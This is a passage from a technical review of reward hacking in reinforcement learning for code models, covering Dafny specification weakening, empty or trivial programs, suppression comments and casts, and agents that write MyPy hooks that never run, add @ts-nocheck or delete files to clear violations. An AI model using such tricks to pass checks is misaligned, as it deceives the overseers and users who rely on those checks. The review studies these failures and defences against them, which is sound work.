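Fixing the specification in advance prevents the model from weakening it. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), did this for programming exercises translated into Dafny. Qwen2.5-7B received the specification and wrote the code and its proof. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. Changing the specification also gave a reward of 0. Training used no KL penalty.

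The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because of the partial credit, this means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then looked at the outputs for five of the tasks, and found that they had quickly become short and repetitive. They exploited two kinds of fault in the specifications:

- **Weak postconditions.** One task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0.
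- **Leaked answers.** A task about farmland included a helper function that computed the required area, for use in the postcondition. The model called the helper and returned its result.

Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they meet their specifications. Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the overall gain came from flawed specifications, but a second run suggests that much of it did. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the answer and weren't trivial. On held-out tasks from this set, the reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

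The filtered tasks were also harder, which slows learning regardless of the quality of the specifications. If 0.3% of attempts succeed, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and a pass/fail reward provides no learning signal in the other 98%.

Tan next allowed a larger, 30-billion-parameter model up to four attempts at each task and gave it the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis compares this with the 9.7% from the previous run, but the model, the number of attempts and the scoring all differed between the two runs.

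The model learned little about repairing its own code. In the training logs, it succeeded on the first attempt 242 times. In the 558 cases where the first attempt failed, it later succeeded in only 14 and produced empty or nearly empty code in 293. The reward may have encouraged empty code, because code that compiled but failed verification still earned 0.1, and an empty function body often compiles.

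### Partial credit for partial proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, address the shortage of successes by using more of the verifier's output. To verify a program, Dafny breaks the job into many small *proof obligations*, such as "this index is within bounds" or "this postcondition holds". When a proof fails, it lists the obligations it couldn't prove. The reward is based on a weighted average:

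Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w

where r is the share of obligations in a category that the program meets, and w is the category's weight. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety (such as array bounds) 0.5 each, and invariants and termination 0.25 each. Only categories that the task requires count. A fully verified program gets 2 extra points, for a total of 3. An audit gives a lower score to submissions that change the specification or assume what they should prove than to honest failures.

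The number of obligations in each category is fixed before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by writing a program with less to prove. A trivial program can still earn partial credit. For `FindFirst`, a function that always returns 0 satisfies two of the three postconditions and scores at least 0.67. That is well short of 3, but it could be the best score in a group with no complete solution.

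In practice, the partial credit helped. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which could call the verifier repeatedly over up to 20 turns. These are the shares of held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, that it verified:

| Training | Writes only the proof | Writes code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
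| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial-credit reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The pass/fail run used the same settings apart from the reward, so the comparison is a fair test of partial credit. Partial credit made little difference when the model only had to write the proof, but a large difference when it also had to write the code. In the code-writing runs, a second model, trained only to write proofs, could complete the first model's work. Without the second model, the partial-credit figure was 88.7%. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which somewhat inflates the results for all the trained models.

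Smaller models gained much less. The 14B model went from 41.8% to 50.0% on the same code-writing tasks.

How meaningful these percentages are depends on the quality of the specifications. Tan's filter removed 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks in its pool, some because they were too easy and others because their specifications were unfaithful or gave away the answer. The audit used by Ma and colleagues checks that the model leaves the specification unchanged, but not that the original specification was good.

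In an experiment on real Python projects, the model had to fix a reported bug and also prove a simplified version of the correct behaviour. The share of held-out bugs it fixed, according to each project's own tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But the reward also included test results, so the gain doesn't show that proofs alone lead to working code.

### With no specification at all

In each of the failed runs, training weakened whatever the model was free to change. In *Re:Form*, the code was fixed, so the specifications became weaker. Tan fixed the specifications, and the programs shrank to the minimum that satisfied them. Feng and colleagues rewarded programs only for compiling, with no task-specific requirements, and the programs shrank to `panic!`.

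A memory-safety check is also a specification, but it is the same for every task and requires only that the program do nothing invalid. An empty program satisfies it as easily as `return 0` satisfies "the result is not negative". The model has no written specification to weaken, but it can still earn the reward by writing a trivial program.

The direct evidence for this comes from the Rust compiler, so applying it to model checkers is an inference, and the details would differ. For example, Kani would reject a function that always panics, but not one that returns a default value.

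The incentive to write trivial code also depends on how often genuine attempts fail. In Feng and colleagues' system, fewer than half of the Qwen model's translations compiled before training, so trivial code could roughly double the pass rate. A model whose ordinary code passes 95% of the time could gain at most five percentage points by writing trivial programs.

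## Whether a safety-only reward damages functional correctness

A *safety-only reward* depends only on whether code passes a generic safety check. Yao and colleagues tried one early in their work on REAL, using the CyberSecEval prompts from Meta's Purple Llama project and rewarding a model only for the quality of its code. The model learned to write empty code or only comments. Yao and colleagues give no figures for these runs, but cite them as the reason for adding unit tests to the reward.

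A model can arrive at the empty program gradually, without first sampling it by chance. Suppose each statement has an independent 2% chance of causing a finding. A program of 30 statements then passes 55% of the time, one of ten statements 82%, and an empty one always. At any length, the model's shorter samples get higher rewards on average, so training keeps removing statements, though comments can stay because analyzers ignore them. The reward doesn't fall when a cut removes something the task needs.

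Additional generic checks don't close this gap. *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (2025) describes a model that writes smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The reward gives 0.3 for code that compiles, 0.5 for passing a set of security rules and 0.2 for explaining the reasoning in the right format. An empty function with a correctly formatted explanation could in principle earn the full reward. The risk is lower than for most models, because this one first learns to imitate about 8,000 worked examples reviewed by experts, and a KL penalty then limits how far it moves from what it learned.

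### REAL's ablation

The empty programs came from early trials. Yao and colleagues later compared three rewards by training Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with the safety check alone, with unit tests alone, and with both (a *hybrid reward*). The safety check was their own detector on SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL, and the type checker MyPy on APPS+. The table gives percentages of test tasks before and after training with the safety-only reward. The last column gives the joint rate with the hybrid reward.

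| Benchmark | Size | Works: before | After | Clean: before | After | Both: before | After | Both: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8 | 7.3 | 36.0 | 92.7 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 39.6 |
| | 3B | 28.0 | 15.9 | 33.5 | 90.2 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 60.4 |
| | 7B | 29.9 | 34.1 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 61.6 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2 | 35.3 | 54.1 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 35.3 | 69.4 |
| | 3B | 60.0 | 55.3 | 45.9 | 100.0 | 27.1 | 55.3 | 84.7 |
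| | 7B | 64.7 | 63.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 63.5 | 85.9 |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 99.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| | 3B | 49.9 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 93.8 | 9.8 | 44.3 | 52.4 |
| | 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 15.8 | 94.4 | 10.8 | 54.1 | 62.0 |

Functional correctness fell in eight of the nine cases, but by very different amounts. On APPS+, the smallest model went from 102 working programs to 23, while the largest went from 306 to 293, a drop that could be due to chance. The only increase was seven tasks out of 164, for the 7B model on SecCodePLT+.

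Compared with the untrained model, safety-only training raised the joint rate, the share of programs that both worked and passed the check, in eight of nine cases. Yao and colleagues write that this rate drops significantly when either reward is used alone, but they are comparing it with the rate under the hybrid reward. The increase is largest on APPS+, where the 3B and 7B models already solved half the tasks or more and mainly lacked type annotations. A model can add annotations without changing a program's logic, so learning to add them was unlikely to break working code. The joint rates for the two security benchmarks are probably too high, because the detector that measures them also set the reward.

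None of the larger models collapsed as the Rust model in the previous section did when it learned to write `panic!`. One reason may be that REAL gives −1 to any program that fails to run, and Yao and colleagues kept the rest of the training pipeline unchanged for the ablation. If that includes the penalty, a function that always crashes received the lowest possible reward in REAL, whereas the Rust setup gave it full reward. In that case, the "safety-only" reward also included a weak measure of functional correctness. An empty file could still avoid the penalty on the Purple Llama prompts, because it raises no error until something calls the missing function, and those prompts had no tests to call it.

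### Training on tests alone

Rewarding only unit tests caused the opposite failure. It was most extreme on SafeSQL, whose tasks invite SQL injection:

| Size | Works: before | After | Clean: before | After | Both: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 41.2 | 77.6 | 54.1 | 4.7 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| 3B | 60.0 | 85.9 | 45.9 | 8.2 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| 7B | 64.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 5.9 | 58.8 | 3.5 |

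Before training, the 7B model wrote a clean program for 75 of the 85 tasks. After training, it did so for only five, although its unit-test results had improved steadily and it solved far more of the tasks.

The changes were smaller on the other two benchmarks. On APPS+, the share of programs that satisfied MyPy changed by at most about four percentage points. On SecCodePLT+, that share fell at all three model sizes, and the smallest model had the largest drop, from 36.0% to 14.0%. The joint rate still rose on both benchmarks at every size because many more programs worked.

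The safety-only reward produced a higher joint rate than the tests-only reward in five of the nine cases, a lower one in three and the same rate in one. It did better wherever the untrained model was fairly good at the task but mostly failed the check, as on APPS+ at 3B and 7B. It did worse on APPS+ at 0.5B, where the untrained model could rarely solve the task. Safety-only training therefore does the most damage to weak models.

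### Reweighting or drift

Two processes could lower functional correctness. Training might only reweight the programs the model already writes, which lowers correctness if incorrect programs pass the safety check more often than correct ones. Or the model might drift towards simpler code than the reweighting formula predicts.

REAL's figures allow a rough test. If training only reweights, the share of correct programs among the clean ones should stay the same on each task. Dividing the joint rate by the clean rate gives this share for a whole benchmark, a calculation that Yao and colleagues did not make themselves. In percent, before and after safety-only training:

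| Size | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10.2 → 7.9 | 37.0 → 35.3 | 23.0 → 4.4 |
| 3B | 32.7 → 13.5 | 59.0 → 55.3 | 69.9 → 47.2 |
| 7B | 28.1 → 34.3 | 66.7 → 63.5 | 68.3 → 57.3 |

The share fell in eight of nine cases, which suggests drift. The falls are small on SafeSQL, where the formula predicts 31, 50 and 57 working programs for the three model sizes and the models wrote 30, 47 and 54. On APPS+ it predicts 119, 340 and 335 programs that work and are clean, and the models wrote 23, 230 and 281.

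But pooling many tasks can produce such a fall without any drift. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for an easy task and 100 for a hard one. On the easy task, 40 are clean, and 36 of those are correct. On the hard task, 10 are clean, and 2 of those are correct. Overall, 38 of the 50 clean programs are correct, or 76%. After perfect filtering, every program is clean, and the share of clean programs that are correct is still 90% on the easy task and 20% on the hard one. But the overall share drops to 55%, because the hard task now makes up half of the clean programs instead of a fifth. Short, easy problems probably pass MyPy more often, so this effect likely explains some of the fall on APPS+.

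Overall functional correctness avoids the problem because it gives every task the same weight before and after training. For the 0.5B model on APPS+, it fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. Reweighting alone would explain this only if wrong programs passed MyPy about five times as often as correct ones on a typical task. Over all tasks before training, 25% of correct programs passed, against 21% of wrong ones, so drift is the better explanation. The same reasoning points to drift for the 3B model on SecCodePLT+, where correctness nearly halved. For the 7B model on APPS+, a difference in pass rates of about 10% would be enough for reweighting alone to explain the change, so drift may have played no part.

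The tests-only runs on SafeSQL depart most clearly from the formula. Those tests reward spliced and parameterized queries equally. Before training, 50 of the 7B model's 55 working programs were clean, but afterwards only 3 of 74 were. If training had only reweighted, most working programs should still have been clean. Pooling can't explain the drop, because at least 47 tasks that had a clean, working answer before training no longer had one.

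Yao and colleagues don't say why the model abandoned safe queries. Spliced queries may be easier to get right when a task has optional conditions, but the untrained model's output gives little support for this, since 50 of its 75 clean programs worked and only 5 of its 10 flagged ones did. The shift is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because all three model sizes moved in the same direction.

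One weakness of the formula is that it treats every task separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that favours a short answer to one task makes short answers more likely on others, including tasks where a short answer can't work. Any feature of the answers that correlates with reward can spread this way, whether or not it caused the reward.

### Losses without a safety reward

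Changing models to write more secure code can harm their ordinary programming even when no safety reward is used. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly edited a small part of each model's 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The edits often raised the share of secure programs by 15% to 25% for the types of flaw in those pairs. They also lowered scores on HumanEval, a set of short exercises that have almost nothing to do with security.

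Sun and colleagues then trained the edited models on ordinary programming while restricting changes that would undo the edits. This raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by 11.7 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the output. The models thus regained most of the lost ability while largely keeping the security gains.

Security instructions in a prompt can also reduce functional correctness, with no change to the model's parameters. In the SecPI paper, Wang and colleagues added such instructions to the prompts for two since-superseded OpenAI models. On LiveCodeBench, o4-mini's score fell by 4.1% and o3's by 6.2%. When models were instead trained to reason about security without being told to, their scores stayed roughly the same. Security reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily reduce functional correctness, but instructing a model to consider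 security on every task can.

Wu and colleagues measured the cost of a security reward more directly by removing parts of SecCoderX's reward one at a time. That reward has no unit tests. It combines the vulnerability detector's verdict with measures of how closely new code resembles the original model's answer in length and structure. Wu and colleagues included the length measure partly because empty code would always count as safe. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two security benchmarks, removing a part changed the results by these amounts, in percentage points:

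| Part removed | Safe | Function | Safe and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Structure | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |

The detector's verdict lowered functional correctness by about three points and raised safety by six. Removing the structural comparison made the model's code slightly safer but reduced functional correctness further. Wu and colleagues suggest that freedom to restructure code helps a model find security fixes but risks losing the program's intended function. They did not test the verdict entirely on its own, so their results don't show how far functional correctness would fall if it were the only reward.

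A model may also score better on a scanner without improving its joint rate. As a baseline for their token-level method, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with ordinary PPO. On CodeLMSec, which only scans programs, the share rated secure rose from 75.9% to 84.5%. On CWEval, the joint rate for C and C++ fell from 28.9% to 26.9%. The percentages imply 52 tasks, so this is a difference of one task. In Python, the joint rate rose by less than a percentage point.

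Quan and colleagues also compared two supervised methods, SafeCoder and DiSCo, on three models. Both methods raised every model's CodeLMSec score and lowered its joint rate in C and C++ by one to five tasks. No single drop is convincing, but the joint rate fell in all six comparisons. This pattern also fits the audit of earlier methods, in which scanners passed many programs that didn't run.

### The case that safe code is better code

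In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) argue instead that security and function are "synergistic", because filtering out insecure code also tends to filter out bad code. Their *process reward model* scores a program piece by piece as it is written. They trained it on vulnerable code and its repairs, labeled by analyzers such as CodeQL and by human experts. It scores only security, but when it was used to rank samples from a code model, the top-ranked samples were also more likely to work.

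On CWEval, Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM to choose from 20 samples per task, which raised functional correctness by 11.1 points and the joint rate by 13.0. On LiveCodeBench, they compared it with ranking programs by the probability the code model gave them. With a 7B code model, SecCodePRM's first choice was correct 41.5% of the time, against 40.5% for the probability ranking. With a 32B model, the figures were 55.2% and 53.2%. When they allowed five choices with the 32B model, SecCodePRM did slightly worse than the probability ranking, at 59.7% against 60.3%.

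These results show that selecting programs by a security score can yield good programs without hurting function, but they are weaker evidence for synergy between security and function. A general-purpose process reward model with no security training also beat the CWEval baseline by a large margin, so much of that gain may come from recognising competent code in general. SecCodePRM could have learned to do the same from its training data, since repaired functions usually come from careful programmers. Yu and colleagues give much the same explanation when they suggest that safe code in their data is also high-quality code.

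Selection also limits reward hacking in a way that training doesn't, because the code model in the selection experiment never changes and so can't learn to exploit flaws in the ranking. If the model writes a particular program with probability p, the chance that the program appears among 20 samples is at most 20p, so no ranking can select it more often than that. An empty answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples could be the final choice in at most one of every 500 tasks, even if it gets the highest possible score. In training, rewarding an empty answer makes the model more likely to write another, and after enough updates a rare answer can become the usual one.

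Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, put this difference to the test by using SecCodePRM as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO on SecCodePLT+, giving half the weight to unit tests and half to a security score. In separate runs the security score came from SecCodePRM or from REAL's detector. They then measured the joint rate on held-out tasks with the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which had played no part in the reward for security:

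| Security half of the reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Executed attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |

The last row is Le's own method, which runs attacks against the program and lowers the reward if one succeeds. When the 3B model was trained on either of the other two scores, its reward kept rising while its held-out joint rate peaked and then declined. The score had been useful for picking better programs from a fixed model's outputs, but it became a poor measure of program quality once a model was trained to maximize it.

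Memorisation alone probably does not explain the loss of functional correctness, because the models trained with executed attacks also went through the 655 training tasks 50 times and lost much less. The KL penalty could have done little to prevent the loss in any of the runs, because its coefficient was 0.001. In the reweighting formula, that value allows the odds of a program that passes the security check to grow by a factor of e^500. The models trained with SecCodePRM or REAL's detector also moved further from the original model than those trained with executed attacks.

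Le and colleagues report only the joint rate for these runs, so the decline could come from broken code, flaws that the security score missed, or both. Missed flaws seem more likely, since half the reward came from unit tests. Each configuration ran with three random seeds, which makes these results more reliable than most single-run comparisons in the field. They show that results from ranking samples can't be carried over to training, though they don't rule out that security and function can improve together.

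### Larger and newer models

REAL's ablation tested Qwen2.5-Coder models from 2024 with up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally lost less correctness. On SafeSQL, safety-only training reduced the number of working programs by 14% at 0.5B parameters, 8% at 3B and 2% at 7B. On APPS+, the reductions were 77%, 7% and 4%. On SecCodePLT+, the number fell by 43% at both 0.5B and 3B but rose by 14% at 7B. A stronger model's samples are more likely to include a program that is both safe and correct, which training can then reinforce instead of a trivial one. The Rust translation model, which also had 7 billion parameters, shows that size does not guarantee this.

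The nearest test on a newer model is *SecureVibe*, in which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent that works on whole projects. They first gave it supervised training on security tasks, then continued training from that same model in two ways.

One method used reinforcement learning with a reward based on functional and security tests. The other used a copy of the model as a teacher, without any test results. The teacher received a security hint for each task, such as the type of flaw to expect or the description of a known vulnerability. The student attempted the task without the hint, and training moved its predictions towards the teacher's at every token. The hints were specific to each task, unlike a generic check, but the teacher's extra information was entirely about security, so the method closely resembles a safety-only reward.

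On both benchmarks, the second stage raised the share of the hint-trained agent's solutions that passed both the functional and security tests, but fewer solutions passed the functional tests overall. Most of REAL's safety-only runs showed the same pattern, with a model one-fifth the size and far easier tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the hints sometimes made the model concentrate on security and neglect the feature it was meant to build. The agent trained with test results improved on both measures in the second stage, and its functional pass rate ended an average of 9.8 points above the original model's.

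Training with hints also doesn't reward the student for submitting nothing, because the student imitates a teacher that still attempts the task. If a clean scan were the only reward, an empty submission would earn it, and the same agent would probably lose more functional correctness than it did with hints.

One supervised run by Wang and colleagues lends some support to the idea that safe code is better code. After training only on secure solutions, the model completed more tasks, but its solutions were not reliably more secure. The training examples had passed both functional and security tests, and the model apparently learned more from their correctness than from their security. Examples that had passed only a scanner would not have provided this benefit.

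## Suppressed warnings and other ways to switch a check off

A model that passes a check by writing an empty function gives up any reward for working code. It can often earn more reward by keeping the flawed code and switching the check off. Most checks have an official way to do this, because they raise false alarms that programmers need to silence. A *suppression* is a comment, setting or language feature that stops a check from reporting a possible defect without fixing it.

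Programmers often suppress warnings. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments for Pylint in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every six files. Common reasons were false alarms, badly chosen settings and misleading warning messages. In the ten projects they studied closely, 50.8% of the suppressions no longer hid anything. Another 59 silenced at least 184 warnings that arose only after programmers had added the suppressions.

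### Five kinds of suppression

| Kind | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | `noqa`, `type: ignore`, `nosec`, `eslint-disable` | Hides findings on a line, in a block or in a whole file |
| Opt-out type | TypeScript's `any`, casts | The type checker accepts the value without checking it |
| Language feature | Rust's `unsafe` | Permits operations that the compiler can't prove safe |
| Unproved statement | Dafny's `assume` | The verifier treats the statement as true |
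| Configuration | Disabling a rule, excluding a folder | The tool checks less code, or checks it for less |

Suppression comments are the easiest kind to find and remove, because a text search picks them up and deleting them doesn't change what the program does. The other kinds are part of the program or its setup. Most things computed from a value of type `any` also go unchecked.

Wrapping the faulty `strip_header` function from earlier in a Rust `unsafe` block would not remove the compiler error, because the borrowing rules still apply there. But a model could turn the reference into a raw pointer, which the borrow checker doesn't track, and read through it inside an `unsafe` block. The function would then compile, but it would compare the wrong bytes.

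### One type error, four versions

This Python function should multiply a quantity by a price, but the price arrives as text:

```python
# Original
def total(quantity: int, price: str) -> float:
    return quantity * price

# Repaired
def total(quantity: int, price: str) -> float:
    return quantity * float(price)

# Silenced with a comment
def total(quantity: int, price: str) -> float:
    return quantity * price  # type: ignore

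# Silenced with a cast
def total(quantity: int, price: str) -> float:
    return cast(float, quantity * price)
```

Python multiplies text by repeating it, so the original code doesn't crash. MyPy reports that the code returns text where it should return a number. The repair converts the price to a number before multiplying. The comment hides the report, and the cast declares the result to be a number without converting it.

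| Version | MyPy findings | Findings with comments removed | Three items at "4.50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | "4.504.504.50" |
| Repaired | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Comment | 0 | 1 | "4.504.504.50" |
| Cast | 0 | 0 | "4.504.504.50" |

A reward based on the number of findings gives the repaired version and both silenced versions the same score. If these three and the original form a GRPO group, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.58 and the original gets −1.73. Removing the comments before the scan changes the advantages to +1 for the repair and the cast and −1 for the other two, so the cast still scores as well as the repair.

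A unit test would catch the wrong total, but ordinary tests miss the spliced query from the database example. If the line ends with `# nosec`, a default Bandit scan would miss the query too, so the code could earn the full reward even if that reward combines unit tests and Bandit.

Suppressions are also easy to reuse, because the same comment works on almost any line, while each type error needs its own repair. Astral's documentation for ty, its Python type checker, shows a comment silencing the error on a line that adds the number 10 to the string "test" and would crash when run.

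### Do models do this?

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) is the largest comparison with human programmers. It covers 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by coding agents and 269 by people, all involving types in TypeScript. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The agents also more often used casts and a mark that declares a value present without checking.

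That ninefold gap probably overstates the difference in habits. Lee and colleagues put the gap at about a third of a standard deviation. This implies a standard deviation of around six, so a minority of pull requests with many additions must account for much of the average. Agents also used more of every other advanced type feature, including the sound ones, which suggests that their pull requests contained more typed code. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The counts don't show how many of the additions were meant to silence an error.

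In two experiments, models could finish a task quickly by silencing the check. In *Why do models task game?*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to add a marker file to a Python project and write a *hook*, a script that runs MyPy before each commit and blocks the commit if MyPy finds errors. The project already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs the model didn't fix them, typically because it wrote a hook that checked only the Python files in the current commit. The marker isn't a Python file, so that hook had nothing to check when the marker was committed alone.

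The model took these shortcuts less often when the prompt said the hook would be reviewed, though the drop was smaller when the reviewer was a simple pattern-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. Against the script, the most common trick was a hook that would run MyPy on every file only if the commit included a Python file. The hook contained the command the script was looking for, but the command never ran.

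*Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* repeated the task with a smaller model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, and three different numbers of errors, with 100 runs for each:

| Type errors | Honest commits | Workaround commits | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 |

Workarounds include skipping the hook, deleting it and silencing MyPy. They didn't become measurably more common as the amount of work grew, but honest commits disappeared. In a further test with 258 errors, promising partial credit for each error fixed raised the number of runs that began real repairs from one, under all-or-nothing grading, to 41. The number of workarounds was 12 in both cases.

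Evidence from everyday use is mostly anecdotal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent wrote a loop that added `@ts-nocheck`, which turns off type checking for a whole file, to the top of the files in two directories, reasoning that this would resolve the problem quickly. Severe weakening of checks occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions, but that includes skipped reviews and unauthorised merges, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. The makers of thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, a tool that checks suppressions, write that AI assistants add them "frequently", but give no data.

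### Copied habit or learned trick

None of these studies compares a model before and after training with a checker as the reward, so they can't show whether the reward caused the behaviour. Human code in the training data contains many suppressions, and models may just be imitating them. Training logs and system cards from AI labs that count suppressions are hard to find.

The closest to a direct test is the C-to-Rust training by Luo and colleagues. The training setup favored using `unsafe` more, since it could help code compile and carried no penalty, but the models' use of it did not consistently increase.

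Training can teach models other tricks. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems in an environment with a loophole. It discovered the loophole during training, and only then began to exploit it regularly. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned such behaviour very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for it. In one run, reward hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

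Even if models pick up the habit of suppressing warnings from people, a reward that ignores suppressions would be expected to make it more common. Suppose that 16% of a model's programs for a task pass the type checker, and that 1% of all its programs pass only because of a suppression. Keeping only the passing programs would raise that share to about 6%.

### Rules against suppression

The most direct remedy is to run the tool with suppressions disabled. Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, has a `--disable-nosem` option for this, but developers can forget to use it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a Cisco scanner that runs Semgrep without the option. The scanner flags `return eval(data)`, which runs text as code, but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`, and its report doesn't mention the suppression. A reward built on the same command would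 miss suppressed findings in the same way. Disabling suppressions also brings back every false alarm that programmers had silenced for good reason, and it has no effect on casts, `any` or `unsafe`.

Developers can instead score each new suppression as a finding, leaving out the many that existing projects already contain. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) describes a linter rule at Facebook that worked roughly this way, reporting any attempt to suppress certain other rules. Programmers could suppress that rule too, so Abramov relies on human reviewers to catch such cases. In training, a separate script that doesn't obey suppression comments could count the new ones.

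*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured the effect of a similar rule against a different evasion. Coding agents had to fix rule violations planted in pull requests, and some cleared a violation by deleting the new file that contained it. The checker normally reported such deletions to the agent. Without these reports, deletions rose substantially for all three models, from 7 to 19 of 125 runs for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1. The experiment involved no training, and Wynter's company sells the checker.

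Penalties depend on an accurate detector. *Steering RL Training* found that penalizing detected hacks worked better than screening them out of the training data, but did more damage to coding ability when the detector was inaccurate. Some models learned to exploit the detector's flaws. A text search can find `type: ignore` with few mistakes, but it is much harder to tell a necessary cast from one used to evade the check.

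Configuration needs separate protection. Wynter made the project's rule files read-only, and a training system can also grade every program with its own clean copy of the settings. But some legitimate tasks require changes to the configuration, and a fixed copy can't grade those properly. The DeepSeek experiment shows what can happen when the model writes the check itself.

The last option is to require a reason for each suppression. The linter thailint reports any suppression that isn't listed with a justification in the file's header, and under its instructions a human must approve each one. Nobody can approve thousands of programs per training step, and a model can write a plausible reason for any suppression, so another model would have to judge the reasons.

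Language models that judge whether code contains reward hacks can make mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacks, including misuse of type hints. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both missed hacks and false alarms lower the score. Newer models may do better.

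### Zero reward for "assume"

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule for verifiers. Like *Re:Form*, it trains models to write specifications for finished Dafny code. It measures a specification's strength by running the code on some inputs, changing the outputs to wrong ones, and counting how many of these wrong input-output pairs the specification rejects. The reward is 0.05 for an answer that contains readable Dafny, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong pairs.

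An answer gets nothing at all if it contains an `assume` statement, alters the code it was supposed to describe, or uses a vacuous annotation such as `ensures true`, which promises nothing, or `requires false`, which permits no inputs. The reward formula shows why this matters:

| Answer | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt that compiles but doesn't verify | 0.20 | 0.20 |
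| `ensures true` | 0.50 | 0 |
| Strong specification, with `assume` in place of a proof | up to 1.00 | 0 |
| Strong specification, proved | up to 1.00 | up to 1.00 |

Without the rule, a model that can't yet prove much would earn more from an empty promise than from a serious attempt. Huang and colleagues worried that the model would learn to write such promises and need many updates to unlearn this. An `assume` would be worse, because the model could use it to earn the full reward for a specification that the code doesn't meet.

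Their experiments removed other parts of the reward but not these safeguards, so it isn't known how often the models would have cheated without them. A filter for vacuous annotations may also miss disguised ones, such as the clause 11 > 10 that appeared in *Re:Form*. That clause rejects no wrong pairs, so it would earn at most 0.50.

### The cost of a total ban

A total ban is reasonable for SpecRL, where an `assume` in the final answer defeats the purpose of the task. It is harder to defend for linters and type checkers. Abramov points out that rules are sometimes wrong or too strict, and that suppressions let a team introduce a new rule without first rewriting all its old code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is a real problem, then repairs real ones and suppresses false ones. Its instructions favour a comment on a single line over an annotation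 for a whole class, which could hide warnings in code added later.

Under GRPO, a ban on suppressions does no harm if a false alarm is unavoidable, because every program in the group loses the same amount and the advantages don't change. It does harm when a program can avoid the alarm by doing less. Suppose three of four programs implement a feature that needs a justified suppression, and the fourth leaves the feature out. If the ban gives the first three a reward of 0 and the fourth a reward of 1, the first three get advantages of −0.58 each and the incomplete program gets +1.73.

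A smaller penalty for suppression also has a drawback. If an open finding scores 0, a suppressed one 0.5 and a repaired one 1, a model that fails to find a repair still scores higher by suppressing the error than by leaving it visible, so training reinforces suppression on the hardest tasks. Developers could permit suppressions only for rules that often produce false positives, but someone would have to maintain a list of those rules for every tool and language.

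## Blind spots: when missed defects are rewarded

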